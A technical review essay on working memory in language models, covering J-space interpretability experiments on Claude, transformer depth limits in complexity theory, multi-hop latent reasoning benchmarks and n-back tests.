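A word in a J-lens reading could be a by-product that the model never uses, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether editing the J-space changed the model's answers. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the residual stream and changed nothing else, the model answered "6".

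The edit itself is simple. Let $V$ hold the two lens directions side by side, and let $c = V^{+}\mathbf{r}$ be the amounts of each in the state $\mathbf{r}$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$). The new state is

$$\mathbf{r}' = \mathbf{r} + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two numbers in $c$.

The researchers repeated this with 50 two-step factual questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

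Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer ("8"), so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8". If the first swap worked only because the "spider" direction contains a little of "8", and so changed the answer directly, both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

This does not show whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the model's activity. To compare them, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split each representation into a J-space part, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Then they swapped each part separately on 90 two-step questions.

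| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the separate representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space contents held at their normal values | 6% |

The small J-space part worked as well as the lens directions. The remainder had some effect, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers held the J-space fixed. This suggests that later layers were reading the remainder and writing the concept back into the J-space.

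A workspace should also make one item available to many processes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But across sixteen kinds of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps of number words never worked at normal strength. The failure with number words makes it harder to use the J-space to explain trouble with arithmetic. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of "six" may not match the lens direction for the word.

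The lens does show intermediate results in longer calculations. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 at the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only near the end. Separate experiments confirmed that each number affected the answer at about the depth where the lens showed it.

Much of what a model does seems to bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and replaced that language's name in the J-space with another's. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" for a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

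The researchers found a similar result for line lengths. The model can break lines at roughly the right column, which requires keeping track of their length, but the lens showed almost no number words while it did so. Number words appeared when the researchers asked how long a line was, and changing them changed the answer. This fits the capacity view fairly well, because it suggests that practised writing can use information that takes up no room in the workspace.

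### Removing the J-space

Swaps change one concept at a time. For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues erased the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to produce next, so that it could still give its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

On ordinary text, most predictions changed far less than on the two-step questions. Where the model's predictions did change, its output stayed fluent but became more generic, losing details it had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The researchers also ran Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks and compared it with an intact Haiku 4.5.

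| Task | What the model has to do | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Little or none |
| Odd one out | Pick the item that doesn't belong | Little or none |
| SQuAD | Find an answer in a passage | Little or none |
| Sentiment | Judge whether a text is positive or negative | Little or none |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | Little or none |
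| GSM8K with written steps | Solve school maths problems in writing | Much smaller loss than with direct answers |
| GSM8K without written steps | Answer the same problems directly | Much larger loss than with written steps |
| Two-step questions | Combine two facts silently | Near zero under heavy ablation |
| Caesar cipher | Decode text with shifted letters | Fell well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Analogies | Complete an analogy | Fell well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
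| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | Fell well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Summarisation | Summarise a text | Fell well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation | Translate a text | Fell well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Sonnets | Write a sonnet | Fell well below intact Haiku 4.5 |

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the ablated model as one that behaved normally but "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The full results are less clear-cut. Ablation also impaired translation, which is a language task, and sonnet writing, which is largely one. Performance on TriviaQA fell sharply too, although the summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space.

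Most of the tasks the model could still do involve choosing, judging or copying something, while most of those it got worse at involve producing something based on what it has worked out or recalled. This distinction overlaps with the one between fluency and reasoning, but it isn't the same.

Too much erasure can also damage fluency. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models to describe their own experience and erased lens directions while the models wrote. Erasing more directions, or erasing them in later layers, tended to make the text incoherent. Haiku 4.5's descriptions became incoherent before they changed in any other way.

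The maths results are the most favourable to the capacity view. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that when a model writes out its steps, the text holds information the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. But writing out the steps also reduces the number of successive steps needed within each forward pass, so the serial-depth view predicts the same results.

Dehaene and Naccache mention a preliminary experiment that bears more directly on memory. The first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that started with "violin" always ended with "river", with a varying number of distracting words in between. Ablating the J-space made the model worse at completing the sequence when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. If this result is confirmed, it would be good evidence that the J-space helps keep information available over a delay.

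### Results on open models

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects several outside responses that Anthropic invited. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts the central finding and describes the J-space as an approximation to a "working memory" for intermediate results. He also tried to replicate the work on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They found that a coding agent could build the lens fairly well from the original paper alone, though they recommend checking the agent's work.

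They reproduced the results on questions that mix languages and on prompts with typos, and found a weak effect when they swapped a concept that the model was about to name. The tests on rhyming poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks experimenter mistakes or a weaker model could explain the failures.

The two-step questions matter most for the capacity view, but their results were ambiguous. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine "Frenchness" with "capital city" and get "Paris" without working out "France" as a separate step. In Claude, the intermediate swap worked earlier than the answer swap, which counts against this explanation, but the Qwen replication provides no such evidence.

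Elie's experiments in *J-space, open models* are a reason for more caution. Elie, who is not an expert in the field, supplied some of the ideas, then let an AI agent run the experiments almost autonomously and write most of the article. One experiment measured how long a small change to the residual stream continues to affect the model's output. If the middle layers retain ideas, the effect of a change there should last longer than the effect of a change elsewhere.

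In two models that the agent tested on passages of 4,096 tokens, the effect faded steadily wherever the nudge began. It faded slowest in the early layers, faster in the middle layers, and fastest in the last ones. This counts against the simple view that the middle layers hold ideas for many words. However, the experiment measured average effects, and information that the model must keep for a task might last longer.

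Elie also gives a "capacity" of 200 to 600, which is the participation ratio of the lens directions for 4,096 common tokens. It measures how varied those directions are, not how many ideas a model can hold at once.

### Is it a single workspace?

A capacity limit only makes sense if the contents compete for the same space. In the invited commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long agree that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but they aren't sure that these form a unified store. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with separate mechanisms and little influence on one another. The J-lens would pick out both kinds, because it detects any representation that tends to influence later words.

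Researchers have found some evidence of shared machinery. Gurnee and colleagues found that MLPs in the middle band amplify lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. They also switched off the 1% of attention heads in these layers that copied lens directions most strongly and faithfully. At the worst-affected layers, only 67% of the top 25 words in the J-lens then stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% with random heads off. The model's preferred next token changed at only 5% of positions. Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence about attention heads inconclusive, because the scores are averages and the heads might carry only parts of the J-space.

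The model also shows something like ignition. The researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the model's activity reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it usually settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache, who had called for such a test, accept that the switch is close to all-or-nothing. But they stress that loops of activity sustain the workspace in the brain, whereas a forward pass runs in only one direction.

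The lens is also limited to concepts that have their own token. "Blackmail", for example, shows up as "black". An extension of the method can handle longer words, but the reading is still just a list. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without any sign of how they are related. If Oberauer is right that the human limit concerns links between items, counting the words in a J-lens reading may not measure the relevant limit.

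### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues give three estimates of capacity, which differ because they count different things. For the largest, they rebuilt the model's activity from more and more lens directions until adding another improved the match less than adding a random direction would. In the middle band, this typically happened at around 25 directions.

But several directions can stand for the same idea. After a model had read only the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave models lists of 80 words and checked, at each comma, how many of the words read so far were among the top 25 in the J-lens. When the words were unrelated, the count was only about six, and it stayed the same as the list went on. This count includes words that appeared in any layer of the middle band. In a single layer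 it was one or two, apparently because different layers can hold different words.

Lists of related words gave a very different result. Within the first few items, nearly all 80 words were in the J-lens, including ones the model had not read yet. The model seems to have represented a category, such as animals, through many of its members. When the list moved on to colours, the animal words disappeared from the J-lens within a few words.

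Dehaene and Naccache had thought 25 was high compared with the three or four items usually estimated for people, and suspected that it included a lot of repetition. They think the list results confirm that the J-space holds only a few coherent ideas. Butlin and colleagues worry that the count may be too low, because the lens misses ideas that have no token of their own. Nanda is also convinced that the store exists, but not that Gurnee and colleagues are right about every detail of its structure.

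The experiment measured how many list words are active as a model reads, which may be far fewer than it could keep active if a task required it. The models only had to read the lists, whereas people in a memory-span test try to hold on to every item because they will have to repeat it. A model has little need to keep every word active, since attention can look up earlier words. The result therefore doesn't establish that Claude's working memory is about the size of a person's.

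Six is also the best direct result on Sinha and colleagues' word-and-number sums among models without built-in reasoning, but this is probably a coincidence. The models were different, most did worse, and the six words in the J-lens are spread over many layers.

An experiment in the appendix comes closer to measuring performance under load. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on two other things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, both often appeared in the J-lens at the same token. When one was present, the other appeared with probability 0.46, close to the 0.53 expected if neither affected the other. When the model had to think of citrus fruits and calculate 3² − 2, the fruits and the answer rarely shared a token (0.09, against an expected 0.29). The answer reached the J-lens's top five somewhere in the sentence in 95% of trials when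 the arithmetic was the only extra task, but in 72% when the model also had to concentrate on a concept.

If the J-space had a few fixed slots, any two ideas should compete for them. Here two ideas coexisted fairly well, and only a calculation interfered, so the limit may have more to do with processing than with storage. The model never had to answer the sum, so the experiment can't show whether the extra load would have caused a wrong answer. Dehaene and Naccache see the interference as a sign of limited capacity, but they call it moderate and think it unclear whether the limit resembles the human one.

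### Dependence on a workspace is not a limit on its size

Even if a model has a single workspace that reasoning depends on and that holds only a few ideas, a larger one might not let the model solve harder problems, because something else could be limiting its reasoning. The ablation experiments removed most of what the J-space normally holds. They didn't test the capacity view's prediction about what would happen if it had more room than normal.

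The results also give reasons for doubt. The question about the web-spinning animal has one intermediate result, "spider", which would fit into the J-space even on the lowest estimate of its capacity. When ablation makes a model fail such questions, this shows that the model needs the J-space to answer them, but not that an intact model ever exceeds its capacity.

Ablating the J-space also ruins translation and sonnet writing. Intact models do both well without writing out any steps, so a task can depend heavily on the J-space without being hard for them. Needing the J-space therefore can't by itself explain why a long sum done without written steps is harder than a translation.

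Poor performance after ablation could also come from losing either the storage of intermediate results or the control that holds back wrong answers. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. When they erased "France" from the early part of the middle band, the model could still name the country. But when they asked for a country that the sentence was not describing, it was about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake. The J-space evidently helps with control as well as storage.

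Defenders of the capacity view can point out that the dual-task experiment found some competition, and that problems with many values to keep apart at once might fill the J-space. But these experiments don't show that mistakes begin when the J-space is full. It would also help to know whether larger models have larger workspaces, which Gurnee and colleagues leave open.

Opus 4.5's calculation suggests a different limit, the number of steps a model can perform in sequence. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model needs to hold only one running result at a time. But each result depends on the one before it, and 49 didn't reach the top of the J-lens until the final layers. With a few more operations, the model might run out of layers while the J-space still had plenty of room. Nanda readily calls the store a working memory, but he sees the number of successive steps as a major bottleneck. He thinks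 this leads models to write down their intermediate results, especially on the hardest problems.

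## The view that the number of serial steps is the limit

According to the serial-depth view, a model that answers directly fails when a problem needs more successive steps than its layers can perform, no matter how much room it has to store intermediate results. This view has the strongest mathematical support of the four. But the mathematics is about very long inputs, and models often fail on problems that need far fewer steps than they have layers.

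### Following a chain of pointers

Imagine eight boxes, each containing a note with the name of another box:

| Box | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note inside | D | G | A | F | B | H | C | E |

If you start at A and follow four notes, you go to D, then F, then H, then E. You only have to remember one letter and how many notes are left. But you can't skip ahead, because you don't know which box to open next until you read the current note.

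A transformer could follow the chain the same way, using attention to look up one note per layer. A model with 30 layers could then follow at most 30 notes.

However, a transformer works on every position at once, and this allows a shortcut. In the first round, the position for each box looks up the note in the box that its own note names. Every position then holds the result of two steps. In the next round, each position looks up the two-step result of the box it has reached, which gives the result of four steps:

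| Start | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two steps | F | C | D | H | G | E | A | B |
| After four steps | E | D | H | B | A | G | F | C |

The answer for A is still E. Each further round doubles the length of the jump, so ten rounds cover 1,024 steps. The shortcut saves time but uses more storage, because it has to keep a letter for every box instead of the single letter needed to follow the notes one by one. Transformers have room for this because they have a separate vector at every position.

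Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a version of this task that uses a string of letters, such as *baebcabebdea*. Each hop goes back to the previous occurrence of the current letter, then moves to the letter after it. Starting from the final *a*, the first hop leads to *b* and the second to *c*. They proved that a transformer can follow $k$ hops with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, without widening the residual stream as $k$ grows. Then they trained small transformers on problems of up to 16 hops. Models with four layers could follow up to four hops, those with five layers up to eight, and those with six layers up to 16. The models' attention patterns suggested that they had learned something very like the doubling method.

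One extra layer doubled the number of hops the model could follow, although each position had no more to hold than before. This is clear evidence that depth can limit a model.

How good a shortcut can be depends on the problem. To work out whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s (the parity problem), the order doesn't matter, so a model can count all the 1s at once. Rearrangements are harder. Suppose five cups stand in a row and each instruction in a list rearranges them. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so there is little to remember. You can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length. But nobody knows how to handle lists of any length in a fixed number of rounds. (With four cups or fewer, there is a way.)

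*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows that shortcuts are common for finite-state automata, systems with a fixed number of states that can change state with each input symbol. With ordinary training, shallow transformers learned to replace a long series of these changes with a few parallel layers. A task that a person has to do in sequence may therefore need far fewer layers in a transformer than it has steps.

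### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The best-known theorem about these limits places transformers in a class of problems called TC<sup>0</sup>. The class is defined in terms of circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A problem is in TC<sup>0</sup> if there are circuits that solve it for every input length $n$ and meet three conditions:

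- The depth stays the same however large $n$ gets.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$.
- Every gate is a threshold gate, which checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are 1. Ordinary AND, OR and NOT gates are special cases.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers if its numbers have at most $O(\log n)$ bits and its MLPs need only $O(\log n)$ memory. Their circuits are uniform, meaning one program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any $n$. A single forward pass can therefore solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to numbers far more precise than any practical model uses.

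A model with a fixed number of layers does a fixed number of rounds of parallel work. A longer input adds work to each round but doesn't add rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal see this limit as a tradeoff for a design that is easy to train on many processors at once.

TC<sup>0</sup> includes multiplying two long numbers and adding up a long list of them. It also includes the word-and-number sums that Sinha and colleagues' models failed at, since a model could look up all the words at once and then add the values in a fixed number of rounds. This is a problem for the serial-depth view, because the theorem doesn't explain why a model should fail at seven words.

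A theorem about fixed depth also doesn't show how long an input a particular model can handle. To find out, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, let the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length. They proved that this is enough to run any finite-state automaton, including one that tracks the five cups. For an input of $n$ symbols, a transformer needs at most

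$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for any input of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. (The paper gives higher figures, 107 and about 440,000, which seem to leave out the rounding up.)

Logarithmic depth is also enough to work out whether a path connects two points in a network. A 32-layer model can handle 128 points this way. But it needs $128^3$ (about two million) blank tokens as space to work out the connections in parallel, so this shortcut also uses a lot of storage.

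To see whether training finds such solutions, they taught transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track rearrangements of five objects. Doubling the number of rearrangements a model could track with 95% accuracy took about 4.8 more layers, while widening the model helped far less. Their fitted line implies that a 6-layer model can track about 23 rearrangements and a 24-layer model slightly more than 300. A model can therefore perform several steps per layer with enough training on the task.

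### What writing the steps adds

If the model writes each step down, the number of layers no longer limits the total number of steps. In the box example, it can write D, F, H and E, and each letter takes only one lookup. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a general version of this:

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1]$$

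The left side is the set of problems that circuits with about $T(n)$ gates can solve. The right side is the set that a fixed-depth transformer can solve by writing about $T(n)$ tokens. The transformer's residual stream grows in width only as $\log n$, and its numbers have a fixed number of bits. $T$ can be any polynomial.

In the proof, each written token stands for the output of one gate. Attention fetches the values of the next gate's inputs, and an MLP combines them to produce the next token. Since each new token starts again at the first layer, a shallow transformer can simulate a very deep circuit by writing enough tokens.

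However, if the number of written steps grows only as $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length, the model still can't solve anything outside TC<sup>0</sup>. There are so few possible texts of that length that a parallel circuit could try them all at once and pick the one the model would have written. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise finds that a logarithmic number of steps adds little power, while a number proportional to the input length adds significant power on serial problems.

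Li and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to use written steps. Written steps might help only because they provide more information during training, so the experiment included a control model that received the same intermediate answers in training as a model that wrote its steps. The control model had to predict the running result at every position as it read the problem, but it couldn't read its predictions back.

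On rearrangements of five objects, models that didn't write their steps mostly scored about 20%, which is chance. Models that wrote them did well even with few layers. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC<sup>0</sup>, shallow models could handle inputs of reasonable length without writing their steps, though writing still helped. This contrast supports the serial-depth view over the capacity view, because both tasks require holding only one small running result, but only addition has a shortcut.

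The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and it allows different weights for each input length. Training may not find weights that work on problems longer than those in the training data. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) analysed this using an idealised theory of learning in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They found that if transformers have a fixed vocabulary and represent position in standard ways, even those that write their steps can reliably extend what they learn to longer inputs only on problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. The models could do better if they labelled positions with unique tokens and recorded each change to a value.

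Written steps can also spread mistakes. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* that the resulting error can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially, depending on how stable the process is. One of their examples breaks 7 × 26 into four easy steps: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42, and 140 + 42 = 182. If a model writes 15 instead of 14 in the first step and does everything else correctly, it will get 192, so an error of 1 in the first step becomes an error of 10 in the answer.

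### Which conclusions depend on unproved assumptions

The theorem that puts transformers in TC<sup>0</sup> doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. But to conclude that a transformer can't solve a particular problem, you also have to prove that the problem is outside TC<sup>0</sup>, and for most of the interesting problems nobody has done so.

The best example is the problem of tracking five cups as they are rearranged. It belongs to NC<sup>1</sup>, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with $\log n$ and whose gates have at most two inputs. In 1986 David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in NC<sup>1</sup>, so if TC<sup>0</sup> circuits could solve it, TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> would be the same class. Complexity theorists generally believe they are different, but no one has proved it.

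| Claim | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| Fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> | None |
| A transformer that writes $T$ steps can simulate a circuit with $T$ gates | None |
| Fixed-depth transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits can't solve parity on long inputs | None |
| Fixed-depth transformers can't track five cups through lists of any length | TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup> |
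| Fixed-depth transformers can't solve all systems of linear equations | TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Following $k$ hops takes a number of layers that grows with $\log k$, unless the model is very wide | Telling one large cycle from two smaller ones takes many rounds of parallel computation |

These assumptions don't seem to have been settled. In their 2026 paper, Kraus and colleagues still describe the five-object problem as only "believed to be outside" TC<sup>0</sup>. Li and colleagues' parity result, which applies to transformers that round after every addition, needs no unproven assumption, because mathematicians have long known that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can't solve parity without threshold gates.

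Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024, without relying on a conjecture, that a transformer with $L$ layers can't apply $L$ functions in sequence if the prompt is long enough. Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that for a 28-layer model with 7 billion parameters, the prompt would need about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to any prompt a real model will read.

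### Questions that combine two facts

Since the theorems can't show where real models fail, researchers have looked for serial limits in questions that require a model to recall one fact and use it to find another. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon before it can retrieve Yoko Ono. They examined the models' internal activity and found that Lennon appears in the early layers and the model finds the answer only in later ones. The J-space swaps in Claude showed the same order.

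They point out that the second lookup may start too late, because the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact the model needs. If the layers that link Lennon to Ono come before the point where the model identifies Lennon, the model has both facts but can't use them in the right order, even with layers left. If the model wrote "John Lennon", that would solve the problem by sending the name through all the layers again.

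Correct answers to such questions are hard to interpret, because a model might link the subject of the question directly to the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Many texts mention Johansson and the United States together, so a model could guess the answer without working out that the year was 1984. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

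In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing facts and training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on them. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. Both tasks take two steps, so the number of steps can't explain the difference. How a model learned a fact, or where in the network the fact is stored, must matter too.

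Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on natural facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, published in January 2026. One three-step question asks for the flower of the US state that was the Nth to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is goldenrod. Greenblatt chose questions with many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%.

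| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Filler tokens after the question raised the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18% without them. Its built-in reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any reply that returned reasoning as wrong. He put the chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated its scores at just under 10%. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

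A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on the direct questions, but it got 99.7% of the individual facts right, and 96.8% of the multi-step questions right when it wrote out its reasoning.

Greenblatt's most striking result for the serial-depth view is that accuracy fell sharply when a sum was followed by one more step. Asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus Leonhard Euler's age at death, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. Asked which element's atomic number equals the sum of two facts, they got 7.3% and 36.0%. The second set left out atomic numbers as starting facts, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. The extra step also requires little storage, because the model no longer needs the two original numbers once it has their sum.

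Another comparison is less favourable to this view. If serial steps are the main limit, adding up several facts should be much easier than following a chain of the same length, because a model can retrieve all the facts at once. Adding was easier, but by less than Greenblatt had expected.

### Accuracy and the number of steps

Kurtulush looked for the same pattern in standard tests by comparing direct answers with written reasoning in three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Writing out the steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. It added at most 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and ARC.

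Kurtulush also sorted the GSM8K problems by the number of calculations in their solutions. Qwen-2.5-32B's direct answers got much worse as this number increased, while its written reasoning hardly suffered:

| Calculations needed | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2 or 3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4 to 6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more (14 problems) | 7.1% | 92.9% |

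The models might have memorised some of the answers, so Kurtulush repeated the comparison with different names and numbers in the problems. Writing out the steps still added 60 to 65 points.

The serial-depth view predicts this, but so does the capacity view, because a problem with seven calculations usually has more numbers to keep track of than a problem with one. The number of calculations also isn't the same as serial depth, because a model could do some of them in parallel. Kurtulush concedes that the design can't separate the effect of writing down intermediate results from that of doing more computation.

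The serial-depth view doesn't explain why asking the smallest model to reason first lowered its score on a set of programming problems by 28.7 points.

### Failures with layers to spare

The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length and require a correct answer every time. School maths problems are short, and a model could do well on a test without solving every possible problem of that kind. The term "P-complete", which describes the hardest problems in P, applies to families of problems that can grow without limit. Kurtulush uses it for GSM8K and MATH, but a set of word problems with two to eight steps isn't such a family. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves warn that transformers might easily solve hard problems when the input is small.

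Models also fail on problems where depth is unlikely to be the obstacle. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers, which should be plenty for one calculation, yet its direct answers were wrong on almost half of the GSM8K problems that needed only one. It may have had trouble turning the word problem into a calculation, or it may have had little training in answering such problems without writing out the steps.

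*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in models trained from scratch. The models had to identify another person before they could give a birth year, which the researchers call arguably the simplest two-step question. This ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Even then, adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage over guessing. None of the several architecture changes the researchers tried made the models reliable. Models of this size typically have about 30 layers, which should be enough for two steps, so the difficulty seems to be in learning to combine them.

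Parity is another case where a model can have enough depth but learn the wrong method. Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning And Natural Language Length Extrapolation*, trained models on strings of up to 40 digits and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. An ordinary transformer did no better than chance. They suggest that it learns to add up the 1s and check whether the total is even, which fails when the total is higher than any in training.

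They then built a transformer that combines the digits in small groups, reuses the same weights in every layer, and adds layers as the string gets longer. It solved the longer strings perfectly. The extra layers fit the serial-depth view, but the researchers think the model improved mainly because each layer could access only a few items at a time. They call this a form of working memory. If they are right, the ordinary transformer's problem was that it had access to too much information, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the capacity view.

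Training data also matters. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), transformers can learn a proper method for finding connections in a network, but only when trained on the right data.

One of Greenblatt's experiments suggests that some steps are harder than others. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it might need, so it could look up each one in the prompt instead of recalling it. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step questions. Without the tables, every model had scored close to chance on four-step questions. Opus 4.5 can therefore complete four dependent lookups without writing anything down, so its difficulty with recalled facts can't come from the number of steps alone.

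A defender of the serial-depth view can reply that recalling a fact takes more layers than finding it in the prompt, or that the knowledge is in the wrong layers, as Biran and colleagues suggest. This is plausible and would explain why adding one more lookup to a sum hurt performance so much. But it changes the claim, because the limit is then the number of steps of a particular kind that the model has learned to fit into one forward pass, which may be far below what its layers could support. A 6-layer transformer can learn to track more than 20 rearrangements if it is trained on nothing else, so the defender also has to explain why much deeper models learn to chain so few facts.

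## The view that control of information, not capacity, is the limit

According to the control view, models fail because they handle information badly, not because they lack the capacity to hold it. This resembles Engle's attention-control account of human working memory. Most of the evidence comes from giving models tests that psychologists designed for people, which models often fail by using the wrong piece of information when the right one is in the prompt. It is less clear that this explains their failures at silent reasoning, because in many of the tests a model writes its answers over a long series of forward passes.

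People have to remember the items in a memory test because the items disappear. For a model, the items usually stay in the context window, where attention can look them up. In that case, an n-back test measures whether the model can find the letter *n* places back, and a digit-span test measures whether it can copy. The scores can't show how large an internal store is or whether it was full.

### n-back tests and models that did the wrong task

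The first attempt to measure a language model's working memory this way dates from 2023. Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, showed GPT-3.5 sequences of 24 letters, one letter at a time. The model had to reply "m" to a match and "-" to anything else. They ran 50 sequences for each *n* from 1 to 3 and scored the answers with a standard measure of sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

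Here $H$ is the share of matches that the model identified, $F$ is the share of non-matches that it called matches, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model that guesses scores 0, while one that identifies 69% of matches and calls 31% of non-matches matches scores about 1.

Gong and colleagues defined a model's capacity as the *n* at which $d'$ falls to about 1. For GPT-3.5 this was 3, which they called "strikingly similar" to the human limit. But they chose the threshold themselves, and GPT-4 did so much better that they hadn't found its limit by *n* = 3, where they stopped because of the cost. Also, when the items were positions in a grid, GPT-3.5 did better on larger grids, which would be odd if it had a store with three places. They suggest that the positions in larger grids interfered less with one another.

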